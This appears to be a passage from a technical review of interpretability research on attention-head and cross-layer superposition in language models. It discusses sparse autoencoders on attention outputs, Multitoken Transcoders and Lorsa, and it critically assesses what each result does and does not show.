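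The feature's direction is less informative. It stays the same if the stream only carries the feature forward. If layer 5 writes 1 unit in one direction and layer 9 adds 2 units at right angles to it, the feature's overall direction turns by about 63 degrees. But a layer can also read a finished feature and rewrite it in a new direction, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that MLP layers do this to many features. A change of direction therefore rules out passive carrying but doesn't show that the layers computed the feature jointly. A constant direction doesn't rule out joint computation either, since two layers can write their shares in the same direction.

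### The toy model that nobody has built

In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers asked others to construct a toy language model with cross-layer superposition. No one appears to have published one since. The closest trained example is a non-language network that Braun and colleagues used in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

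Their network receives 100 input features. Each feature x is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, and the network has to output x + ReLU(x) for each one. It has only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two successive MLP layers. To see which neurons handled a feature, the researchers multiplied how strongly each neuron read the feature by how strongly that neuron affected the matching output. The trained network used neurons in both layers to compute individual functions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applied a later version of the method to the same network and to one with 102 features and 51 neurons across three layers.

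These networks show that training can divide a computation between layers without anyone designing it to. The task makes this easy because it takes only one step and no later circuit needs the result. It is less clear that the networks compute in superposition. The one-layer version's apparent advantage came from accidental mixing in its noisy residual stream, and the same may be true of the two-layer version, which has the same task and the same kind of fixed random embedding.

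Computation in superposition can arise through training, at least in a single layer. Shi and colleagues cite a network that learned it when researchers penalised the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. But that network lacks the residual connection that makes successive layers parallel. A more convincing toy model would have several layers and a residual stream, and would share neurons more as neurons became scarcer.

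The method that Braun and colleagues tested also favours mechanisms within single layers. It looks for simple mechanisms by penalising the rank of their weight matrices, and rank is defined one matrix at a time. The same computation can therefore count as more complex when spread over two layers than when contained in one. Braun and colleagues acknowledged that this may make mechanisms spread across layers harder to find, so a failure to find them would be weak evidence that they don't exist.

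### What a capacity bound would have to count

A capacity bound for a single layer is the maximum number of features a decoder can recover from a given number of dimensions. It depends on the type of decoder, how often features are active and how much error is acceptable. Shi and colleagues looked for an equivalent bound for features held across several layers but did not find one.

Adding up the layers' widths doesn't give such a bound. In a model with 50 layers and a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, recording the stream after every layer gives 50,000 numbers. But if only the first layer wrote anything, these would be 50 copies of the same 1,000 numbers. The bound would have to account for how each layer's values depend on the earlier ones, so that it doesn't count a feature again at every layer that carries or amplifies it.

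It would also have to specify whether the reader is a researcher, who can examine all 50 recordings together, or a later layer, which receives only the current 1,000-dimensional sum. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* at first joined the recordings into one long vector for its dictionary, but abandoned the idea because a single set of feature strengths for all layers could not show how information moved through the model. Attention also brings in information from other tokens, so the same position can hold very different content in early and late layers.

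A bound on joint computation would have to count neurons across layers and state by which layer each result must be ready. The residual stream may be the wrong place to count, because once the last contributing layer has run, the complete feature is in the stream at a single point, where the ordinary bounds apply. Only the neurons that computed it are spread across layers. But as Shi and colleagues point out, if most features that appear at many layers were computed once and then amplified, the existing single-layer bounds may already describe the limits that matter.

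## Evidence from dictionaries trained on attention outputs

Toy models can't show whether the two predictions of head superposition, shared features and shared heads, hold in trained language models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tests this by training sparse autoencoders on the output of whole attention layers, then tracing each dictionary feature to the heads it came from.

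### One dictionary for all the heads

For each token, head j produces a vector zⱼ, the weighted average of what it copies from the tokens it attends to. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, and each head's vector contains 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues joined the 12 vectors end to end and trained one dictionary to rebuild the resulting list of 768 numbers.

The dictionaries were trained on the heads' joined output vectors from before the output projection W_O, because the layer sums the heads' outputs after that step. Each head keeps its own 64 positions in the joined vector, so any feature's direction can be split into 12 slices, one per head.

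A separate dictionary for each head would be simpler, but it could miss features that show up only in a combination of heads. Suppose that two heads each output a single number and that only one of three features is present at a time.

| Feature present | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | −1 |
| R | −1 | 1 |

Head 1 outputs the same number for P and Q, so a dictionary trained on it can only learn an entry for "P or Q". Likewise, a dictionary trained on head 2 can only learn an entry for "P or R". A dictionary trained on both heads together can have an entry for P alone, because ReLU(½ × head 1 + ½ × head 2) is 1 for P and 0 for Q and R.

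Some researchers have encoded heads separately for other purposes. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained a dictionary on each head of GPT-2 Small so that they could describe the head's behavior using rules such as "'If' earlier, 'then' now". O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, encoded each head's output separately to find the heads involved in a given task. They also counted which codes in different heads occurred together. In the example above, such a count could reveal P, since only P activates both "P or Q" and "P or R", but the researcher would have to search through combinations of heads.

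A joint dictionary can make the opposite mistake and treat features from separate heads as one. If two heads detect different features that nearly always occur together, a single entry for both keeps L0 lower than two entries would, so training may merge them.

### Splitting a feature by head and by token

The activation of a dictionary feature depends on a list of weights w, which also divides into one slice wⱼ per head:

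f = ReLU(Σⱼ wⱼ·zⱼ + b)

Each zⱼ is itself a sum over source tokens s. Writing Aⱼ(s) for the head's attention to token s and vⱼ(s) for what it reads there gives

f = ReLU(Σⱼ Σₛ Aⱼ(s) (wⱼ·vⱼ(s)) + b)

Every term in the double sum belongs to one head and one source token. Adding up the terms by head gives each head's contribution to the activation, and adding them up by token gives each source token's contribution. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

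Suppose a feature responds to questions that begin with "Which", and three heads divide their attention between the words "Which" and "city". Each cell in the table is the attention weight times wⱼ·vⱼ(s), calculated with made-up numbers.

| Head | From "Which" | From "city" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.75 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
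| Total | 3.1 | −0.1 | 3.0 |

With an offset b of −1, the feature's activation is 2. The heads' contributions add up exactly to the sum of 3.0, but the activation also depends on the offset, which belongs to no head, and on the ReLU applied afterwards. A head's share of the sum can therefore differ from the effect of removing it. Head 1 supplies 57% of the sum, but removing it reduces the activation by 85%, from 2 to 0.3. Head 2 alone would not activate the feature.

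The split can differ from token to token. On another token, head 2 might supply the whole 3.0. The dictionary describes the layer's output and doesn't assign the feature to a fixed set of heads. To get an overall score for each head, Kissane and colleagues divided the length of that head's slice of the feature's output direction by the sum of all the slices' lengths, so lengths of 3, 1 and 1 give scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They treat this score as a proxy, since it doesn't measure how much each head contributes on real text.

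The split shows what the heads copied from "Which" but not why they attended to it, a limitation of any analysis that freezes the attention patterns.

### Features in three models

Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, on a two-layer model called GELU-2L, and on one layer of Google's Gemma-2B.

| Model | Layers covered | Dictionary size | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable |
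|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | the second | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 24,576 (49,152 in two layers) | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 80% on average |
| Gemma-2B | layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

"Loss recovered" compares the model's loss when it uses the dictionary's reconstruction with its loss when the layer's output is replaced by zeros. A score of 100% means that the reconstruction gives the same loss as the original output. Because zeros are a harsh baseline, the scores look better than they might with a milder one.

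For the last column, two of the researchers inspected 30 random features per dictionary, leaving out features that almost never activated. The small samples make the percentages imprecise. In the GPT-2 layer with the lowest score, 60% of the sampled features were interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%.

Three kinds of feature appeared in all three models. High-level context features respond throughout a text on some subject, such as pets. Local context features respond for a shorter stretch, such as the rest of a question. Induction features predict that a particular word will come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text.

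The researchers closely examined an induction feature in GELU-2L that predicts "board". A single induction head explained 94% of the variance in its activation. They then found 586 other features in the same dictionary with a score of at least 0.6 for that head, about 5% of the features in use. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head.

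Hundreds of features depend on this head, but it may be doing one job, which is to copy the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared. Luger and colleagues point out that these dictionaries give every feature a single output direction, so a behaviour that writes a different direction for each word is split into many features. The number of dictionary features that depend on a head is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs it does. The search also provides little evidence about sharing between heads, because it selected features that one head dominates.

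### The "Which" feature

The best example of a shared feature in the same dictionary responds in questions that start with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Kissane and colleagues split the feature's activation by head over 10 million tokens and found that three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance.

The split by source token was much simpler. The information that all the heads together copied from "Which" explained more than half of the variance, and more than 95% when the feature's activation exceeded 2. The joint dictionary thus found an understandable feature that no single head accounts for. Kissane and colleagues suggested that such dictionaries could help researchers tackle attention head superposition.

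The split by head doesn't show whether this feature is an example of superposition, because redundancy or plain addition would produce the same split. It would be redundancy if the three heads sent the same signal, and plain addition if they responded to different evidence that the text is a "Which" question. It would be superposition if each head sent a signal that also occurs in unrelated contexts, so that only the combination identified the question, as with P in the earlier example.

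Heads that seem redundant can differ. Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. After looking at the features that depended most on each, Kissane and colleagues guessed that 5.1 needs a longer match between the current text and the earlier passage. Tests that didn't use the dictionary supported this. On sequences of random repeated tokens, when only one token matched, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the token that induction would predict, while 5.1 gave less than 0.3. With longer matches, 5.1's attention to that token rose above 0.7. When the researchers shortened long matches in real text to one token, 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

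A similar study of the "Which" feature could look at text without "Which" questions. If one head still pushed the feature up and the other heads cancelled it, each head's signal would be ambiguous on its own, as superposition predicts. If each head contributed almost nothing outside "Which" questions, redundancy or addition would be more likely. Researchers would then have to check that later layers also read the combination, because the weights w belong to the dictionary and the model doesn't use them.

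Removing one head and measuring the change in the model's predictions is less informative. Rushing and Nanda, whose work Anthropic summarised in March 2024, studied how models compensate for a missing head. For the heads with the largest direct effects, they traced about 30% of the compensation to a step that rescales the residual stream. When several components promote the same word, removing one shortens the residual stream vector without changing its direction much, and the rescaling then amplifies the remaining contributions. This can make the heads look more redundant than they are.

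It is also unclear how typical the "Which" feature is. Kissane and colleagues studied three features in depth. One head produced nearly all of the "board" feature, and the researchers thought a single head could naturally produce features like the one for pets by attending to earlier words such as "dog".

An image model provides weak evidence that features are often spread across heads. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) added up what each of 12 heads in a vision transformer contributed to the model's classification of an image. The contributions were only slightly more concentrated than those from random groupings of the same dimensions, whereas a few heads should dominate if heads specialised. But these totals combine all the features active for an image, so they would look just as evenly spread if an image activated a dozen features,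 each produced by a different head.

### Heads with several jobs

To test the other prediction, Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they judged whether the ten features with the highest slice-length scores were related to each other.

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
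| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Several unrelated features | the rest | about 82% |

From the 14 heads in the first row, the researchers estimated that about 90% of the heads have at least two jobs. The estimate falls to about 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions also count as having one job. It could be too low, since a head with ten related features might have other jobs further down the list. It could also be too high, depending on what counts as related. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of the text, but some of the contexts are unrelated. The researchers counted this head as having several jobs, though they thought "context head" might also be a fair description.

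One case was checked without the dictionary. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. On artificial text for each task, removing this head increased the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. This is good evidence that one head can matter for two quite different tasks.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) likewise found that some heads in language models trained or used for translation help with more than one linguistic phenomenon. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the same relation between words in tests of both formality and inflection, so it may have one general function with several uses.

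These counts don't show that heads share features. The ranking used for GPT-2 favours features that depend mainly on one head, so it misses shared ones. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their inspection can't detect a head's part in attention head superposition.

The clearest case of a head with separate jobs is an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that handles line breaks, years and split words, which Luger and colleagues examined with HeadVis. Earlier research had identified this head only as helping to measure the width of a line of text, using character counts from heads in the previous layer.

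To check that these were different jobs for the head itself, Luger and colleagues collected pairs of tokens between which it moved a lot of information and plotted the main directions of variation in its queries, keys and outputs. Line breaks, years and split words formed separate clusters in all three plots, and these three jobs covered most of the examples they saw. But their description of the simplest job, handling years, was incomplete. The head attends strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones, and they had seen no sign of this limit in the examples.

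A neuron with three unrelated jobs would imply superposition, because it has only one output direction and later layers need other neurons to distinguish the jobs. A head can write to many directions, and the line-width head's output alone is enough for later layers to distinguish a year from a line break. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can have several jobs with or without superposition, but they have not determined whether the line-width head uses it.

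They also know of no confirmed case in a real language model of an attention feature spread over several heads. They would accept as confirmation a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but clear from a few heads together. The "Which" feature does not meet this standard, because no one has shown that its three heads are hard to understand separately. Another convincing case would be a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. A joint dictionary is well suited to finding such features because it can add up weak signals from all the heads.

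### Sharpening one head's attention

Changing how heads attend provides a different kind of evidence. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labeled images and a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

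At first, the model found the matching image in the prompt and copied its label. Later, it relied on memorised pairs of classes and labels, but still needed the correct label to appear in the prompt. By then, the heads in the second layer attended from the new image to the correct label and copied it. Written as a list of skip-trigrams, this behaviour takes one rule for each of the 12,800 classes, but the layer had only eight heads with eight dimensions each.

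On average, each head gave about 80% of its attention to the correct label, but the heads could differ considerably on individual prompts. The researchers wondered why no head had learned to attend only to the correct label, so they sharpened each head's attention by lowering the temperature of its softmax. This means dividing the scores by a number below 1 before turning them into weights. Halving the temperature changes an 80%/20% split between two labels to 94%/6%.

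Sharpening a head's attention improved the model's performance when only that head was active, but often made it worse when all the heads were active. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the heads depend closely on one another, possibly because they hold the rules in superposition. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the interpretation as somewhat speculative.

Adding the heads' outputs could produce the same result. Suppose that three heads give 0.35, 0.6 and 0.6 of their attention to the correct label and the rest to the wrong one, and that the model chooses the label with the higher total. The correct label wins by 1.55 to 1.45. Halving the first head's temperature lowers its 0.35 to 0.22, and the wrong label now wins by 1.58 to 1.42. If the first head is right on most other prompts, it could still do better with sharper attention when used alone, but when the outputs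 are added, sharpening that one head gives its mistakes too much weight.

Counting rules may also overstate the shortage of heads. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer turns each label into something like a typical image of its class. If so, the second layer needs only one rule: attend to the label whose vector resembles the new image. The 64-dimensional residual stream would still have to represent 12,800 classes, but that is ordinary superposition of directions and doesn't require heads to share rules.

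### Larger dictionaries and newer releases

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, later trained a larger dictionary, with about a million features, on the attention output of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But with standard training, 87% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens.

The researchers linked this to attention outputs using fewer dimensions. They measured how many dimensions a layer's output effectively uses, counting directions with little variation as less than a full dimension. Attention outputs used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Keeping only the 39% of directions with the most variation recovered 99% of the attention layer's effect on the loss. Many features in a dictionary that starts from random directions therefore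 begin where the outputs vary little. Wang and colleagues reduced the dead features to less than 1% by starting the features within the directions that the layer uses most and updating only the active features.

One proposed explanation for why attention outputs use so few dimensions is that heads in superposition write to overlapping directions. The overlap fits this hypothesis, but redundant heads would also overlap, as would heads that add up evidence for the same answer. A low effective dimension also doesn't show how many features there are, because a rare feature adds little variation even if the model depends on it.

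Wang and colleagues also found that the output projection W_O accounts for much of the effect, since it strongly shrinks some directions. If the projection almost erases the difference between two head outputs, a dictionary trained before it may separate features that are nearly identical in the input to later layers, while a dictionary trained after it would treat them as one. The number of features that seem to be shared between heads could therefore depend on where the dictionary is trained, although Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features before and after the projection because it is linear.

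Researchers now have many more dictionaries to work with. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it includes attention-output dictionaries for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma-3-12B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionary features, also offers HeadVis for that model's heads, so researchers can look at features and heads in the same model.

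No one appears to have used these releases to count how many features draw on several heads. One could split each feature's activation by head over a large sample of text and record how often no single head dominates. Repeating the count with dictionaries of different sizes would help show whether the sharing exists in the model or comes from the dictionary merging features that occur together.

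## Evidence from layers built to replace attention

A dictionary trained on attention outputs can show that several heads contribute to a feature, but not that this is the best way to describe the layer. A more direct test is to train two substitutes for the layer, one that lets each feature use several heads and one that limits each feature to a single head. If the limited substitute performs worse, features spread over heads are the better description, whatever the reason for the spreading. Anthropic researchers reported such a comparison in 2025. The same year, He and colleagues at Fudan built a different substitute, which learns its own attention patterns.

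### A wide layer that was hard to train

The gated attention block had separated five skip-trigrams by replacing a small layer with a wider one. Jermyn and colleagues tried a similar approach on a language model. They trained a very wide attention layer to reproduce an original layer's outputs from the same inputs, intending each wide-layer head to become one attention feature.

They also penalised complicated heads. After studying many penalties, they found one with the theoretical properties they wanted. For each head, it equals

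(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

W_QK and W_OV are the matrices of the head's two circuits. ‖W‖ is the nuclear norm of a matrix W, the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly W acts along each of its independent directions. The table shows the total penalty for two behaviours when β is 0.75 and every singular value is 1.

| Behaviour | All in one head | Split into rank-1 heads |
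|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated skip-trigrams | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 heads × 1 = 4 |
| Induction with four matching and four copying directions | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 16 heads × 1 = 16 |

The penalty favours splitting the skip-trigrams into separate heads, since each needs only one direction for matching and one for copying. It favours keeping induction in one head because any match can trigger any kind of copying, so rank-1 heads would have to cover all 16 combinations. The skip-trigrams would gain from separate heads only if β were above ½, and induction would gain from staying in one head only if β were below 1.

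The wide layer learned some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues thought poor training was the most likely cause. They struggled to run large numbers of heads efficiently and had no clear measure for comparing the many versions of the loss. They still considered the approach feasible, so the messy results are weak evidence for or against superposition.

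### How a Multitoken Transcoder works

The Multitoken Transcoder (MTC), which the same researchers tried next, avoids much of this difficulty by reusing the original heads' attention patterns. It receives the residual stream at every token of a text, just before one layer of the model. From this it predicts either the output of the layer's attention heads or the whole residual stream after the layer. It has three parts:

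1. An encoder works on each source token separately, as in an SAE. It gives feature f an activation a_f(s) at token s, and most activations are zero.
2. Each feature has a "head loading vector", a list of weights λ with one number per original head. These weights blend the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for the feature, which carries its activations from source tokens to destination tokens.
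3. At each destination token t, a decoder multiplies what has arrived by the feature's output direction d_f and adds up the results over all features.

In symbols,

P_f(t, s) = Σ_h λ_fh A_h(t, s)

ŷ(t) = Σ_f (Σₛ P_f(t, s) a_f(s)) d_f

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 on each of two heads and an activation of 5 at the word "Potter". If the current token gives "Potter" 80% of its attention in one head and 40% in the other, the feature's own attention pattern gives "Potter" 60%, so an activation of 3 reaches the current token.

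The researchers added one artificial pattern in which every token attends only to itself. This lets an MTC imitate an MLP layer, or both move information and process it. Training minimises the squared error plus two penalties: one on the encoder's activations to keep them sparse, and a second, usually much smaller, to stop features from becoming permanently inactive.

An MTC feature always uses the same mix of heads, whereas an entry in an attention-output dictionary can draw on different heads at different tokens. Researchers can also see where an MTC feature's information comes from and where it goes. For these reasons, Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred MTCs, although MTCs are harder to train because they need whole texts rather than single tokens.

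The design also matches the toy model that squeezed five heads into two. Write Pₖ for the pattern of small head k in that model. Before the final ReLU, its output is

Σⱼ (Σₖ Mₖⱼ Pₖ) X Wⱼ

This is an MTC with one feature for each of the five kinds of content, and column j of M is the loading vector of feature j. If each kind of content is a single positive number, these five features reproduce the compressed layer exactly. If every feature had to use only one head, the MTC would need a separate feature for each head that carries a given kind of content, or up to ten features. If real layers resemble the toy model, limiting features to one head should therefore require many more of them.

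### What 100,000 features looked like

Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer and found that many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code broke its pattern. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output was positive until the reversal and negative afterwards.

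Induction features relied mainly on heads the researchers already knew to perform induction. Several of these features often had nearly identical loading vectors. Other groups of features with similar loadings also made sense: one tracked the current position in a sentence or clause, another probably predicted delimiters, and a third handled induction in code.

A common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single softmax head can do this, because its attention weights are never negative. The researchers didn't know what these features were for, but suggested they might detect changes between neighbouring tokens, as edge detectors do in images.

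When the MTC predicted the whole residual stream, many of its features attended only to the current token and behaved like MLP features. Far fewer did so when it predicted only the attention output. The few that remained suggest that attention heads also do some processing that doesn't move information between tokens.

### Limiting each feature to one head

For the main comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained another MTC that kept only one head in each feature's loading vector. This version usually needed an L0 two to four times higher to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, because they attended between seemingly unrelated tokens, or tokens that didn't fit the feature's usual pattern, much more often than features in the unrestricted version did. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

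Some loss is unsurprising because the unrestricted version can still give a feature a single head whenever that works best, so with perfect training it would never do worse. Choosing one head per feature may also make training harder, which would exaggerate the difference. Versions limited to two or three heads would show whether most of the benefit comes from a second head or from broad mixtures.

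The more serious problem is that a one-head limit can require extra entries even when heads merely duplicate each other's work. If two heads have the same pattern and copy the same content, one entry can use either head and double its output, so the limit adds no entries. But suppose one head divides its attention between two tokens as 0.9 and 0.1, and the other as 0.6 and 0.4. Together they give the tokens 1.5 and 0.5. No multiple of either pattern matches this ratio, so the restricted MTC needs two entries where the unrestricted one needs only one, and the duplicated feature counts twice in L0.

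Imperfect copies of this kind may be common. *ProxyAttn* (2025), which speeds up attention on long texts, found that heads outside the first layer mostly focus on the same tokens, especially in deeper layers. The heads differ mainly in how sharply they focus on the top-ranked tokens, as in the example above. But two heads can attend to the same token and copy different things from it, so overlapping attention isn't enough to show that heads are duplicates.

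*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and OLMo both needed substantially fewer heads to account for 90% of their behaviour on a copying task after extra training made their attention much sparser. The original models had therefore spread the task over more heads than it required. But the extra training may have moved work into the remaining heads as well as removing duplicates.

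Cooperation between heads would raise L0 in the same way even without a shortage of heads. In the two-head solution to the skip-trigram task, Head 0 always predicts [4] after [1], and Head 1 cancels the prediction when [0] is absent. An unrestricted MTC can represent this rule with one feature that uses Head 0's pattern minus Head 1's. A restricted MTC needs two entries, one for the prediction and one for the cancellation. This doubles L0, even though the two heads have ample capacity for the task.

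### A control for duplicated work

A third version of the MTC could separate duplication from cancellation by letting each feature use any number of heads but forbidding negative weights. Duplicates could still combine their contributions, but one head could no longer cancel another's misplaced attention within the same feature. The table gives the number of active entries needed in the simple two-head cases.

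| What the two heads do | One head per feature | Several heads, positive weights only | Several heads, any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same content with different patterns | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One cancels the other's misplaced attention | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the positive-only version performed as well as the unrestricted one, duplication or plain addition could explain all the performance lost to the one-head limit. If it performed as badly as the one-head version, duplication could not be the main cause of that loss. Real layers may well contain both cases, so the positive-only version would probably perform somewhere between the other two.

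The control can be wrong in both directions. The two-head skip-trigram solution falls in the second row of the table, so cancellation would not prove that heads are scarce. Features that merely compare neighbouring tokens also need negative weights. Conversely, superposed features might share heads with positive weights despite the resulting errors, and the control would then misclassify them as duplicates.

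Repeating the comparison on models trained with different numbers of equally wide heads would help with these cases. If heads share features because there are too few heads, adding more should narrow the gap between the one-head and unrestricted versions. If heads duplicate one another, the gap should remain or grow, because extra heads leave room for more copies.

The existing results contain one clue against pure duplication. A duplicate head should attend to sensible tokens by itself, but one-head features often connected unrelated tokens, as would be expected if other heads normally cancel some of a head's attention. However, the researchers saw this when inspecting examples and published no count, and a badly trained MTC could produce the same pattern.

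Jermyn and colleagues ended their 2025 update more confident that attention superposition occurs in real models. About a year later, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, still had no confirmed example in a language model and doubted whether the company's toy model captured something that real heads do. These positions are compatible because a lower L0 across 100,000 features can be evidence that heads share work on average without identifying any particular feature in superposition.

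### Whether "where" and "what" belong together

Treating a route between tokens and the information it carries as a single attention feature is useful only if the two are linked. If any information could take any route, one could list the routes and the information separately.

MTCs learn both at once. To test whether this helps, Jermyn and colleagues first compared MTC features with ordinary SAE features. They moved each SAE feature through the single head that carried it most in a given text. The MTC features looked only slightly cleaner. Limiting each SAE feature to one head put it at a disadvantage, but letting that head change with the text gave it an advantage, because an MTC feature's mix of heads is fixed.

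In the second test, which was quantitative, the researchers trained an encoder purely as part of an SAE. In alternating steps on the same texts, they trained a separate decoder to move the encoder's features through attention with one head per feature. The encoder could not adjust to help the decoder. Compared with an ordinary one-head MTC, the combination was slightly better when very few features were active and the error was high. Elsewhere it was about as good or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret because many attended broadly or had several meanings.

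Jermyn and colleagues concluded that "where" and "what" are probably coupled. The second test supports this only weakly, because the two encoders had different goals as well as different information about attention. An encoder that has to rebuild everything in the stream may use features for content that the layer never moves, and would then perform worse even if "where" and "what" were independent. A fairer comparison would train the encoder on the information the heads read, without giving it their attention patterns.

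### A continuum of cluster sizes

A skip-trigram always promotes the same prediction, so its output needs only one dimension. Induction needs many dimensions because it copies whatever word followed the current one earlier in the text. One might therefore expect attention features to form two groups, one with low-dimensional outputs and one with high-dimensional outputs.

An MTC gives every feature a single output direction, so it should split a wide feature into many entries with the same attention pattern and similar loading vectors. Jermyn and colleagues looked for such groups with k-means clustering, which sorts points into k groups, and tried values of k over many orders of magnitude. If there were two families of features, there should have been many small clusters and a few large ones. But cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with steadily fewer clusters at each larger size.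 A dictionary trained on the value vectors of two layers gave a similar distribution.

The researchers suggested that attention features might form a continuum, from rules that move one dimension to broad induction that copies large parts of the residual stream. Induction limited to certain topics, for example, could fall in between.

But cluster size is an unreliable measure of dimension. In Kissane and colleagues' dictionary for GELU-2L, one induction head was the main contributor to 586 features, while a typical head has only 64 or 128 dimensions. A dictionary can give each copied word its own entry even when the words' directions overlap. The size of a cluster then depends on how many different things the head copies and how often they occur in text. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so they could make the distribution of cluster sizes look smooth even if it came from two distinct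 families. K-means also returns k clusters whether or not the data contain natural groups.

### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, is closer to the wide layer that Anthropic's researchers struggled to train. He and colleagues give the substitute thousands of attention heads, each with a single number as its output. For Lorsa head h at token i, that number is

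z_h(i) = Σⱼ A_h(i, j) (v_h·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the layer's input at token j, and v_h is the one direction the head reads. Only the K heads with the largest values of z write to the output. Each adds its z times a fixed direction, and training minimises the squared difference between the total and the original layer's output.

Learning separate query and key matrices for every head would require many more parameters, so groups of heads share them. In the Lorsa for Pythia-160M, 64 heads share each set of QK weights and differ only in what they read and write.

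| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

These numbers are design choices, so they don't measure how many attention features exist. Most Lorsa heads were inactive, as were most features in the SAEs that He and colleagues trained for comparison. They note that a group of heads with shared QK weights is almost the same as one original head, except that only a few of its output dimensions are active at a time. Counted this way, the Lorsa for Pythia has 96 wide heads rather than 6,000 independent ones.

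QK weights could be shared quite widely without much loss of accuracy, and performance fell sharply only when there were fewer sets of QK weights than original heads. The original layer could still contain many attention features, because features can use the same attention pattern and differ in what they copy. But if many features each had their own pattern, we might expect accuracy to keep improving as the number of patterns grew far beyond the number of heads.

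In a test similar to Anthropic's one-head limit, He et al. fixed Lorsa's QK weights to those of the original heads, so each Lorsa head had to use one original head's pattern. The unexplained variance was 12.4%, compared with 11.2% when training started from the same weights but could change them, and 11.3% when it started from random weights. Lorsa therefore benefits from patterns that no original head has. The benefit looks smaller than in Anthropic's experiment, but the two can't be compared directly because Anthropic measured the extra L0 at equal error, whereas this test measured the extra error. Learned patterns may also help for reasons other than combining heads.

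### Tracing Lorsa heads to original heads

To find out which original heads a Lorsa head corresponds to, He and colleagues used oblique projection, a way to write one vector as a combination of others that need not be at right angles. They wrote each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs, and the coefficients give that original head's share of each Lorsa head.

Suppose that two Lorsa heads write (2, 0) and (1, 1), while two original heads write (2, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). Both pairs add up to (3, 1). The original heads can be written as

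(2, 0.5) = 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1)

(1, 0.5) = 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1)

The first Lorsa head therefore comes 75% from the first original head and 25% from the second, and the other Lorsa head comes equally from both. In a trained model, the shares only approximately add up to 100% because Lorsa doesn't reproduce the layer perfectly.

He et al. averaged the shares over more than a million tokens for all the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M. They then counted the fewest original heads needed to supply more than 90% of each Lorsa head.

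| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | about half |
| 2 | about a quarter |
| 3 | about an eighth |
| More than 3 | about an eighth |

The share of learned units spread across multiple heads is about 25% in the paper's main text but about half in the detailed breakdown. The lower figure would fit either the share that needs exactly two heads or the share that needs three or more, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

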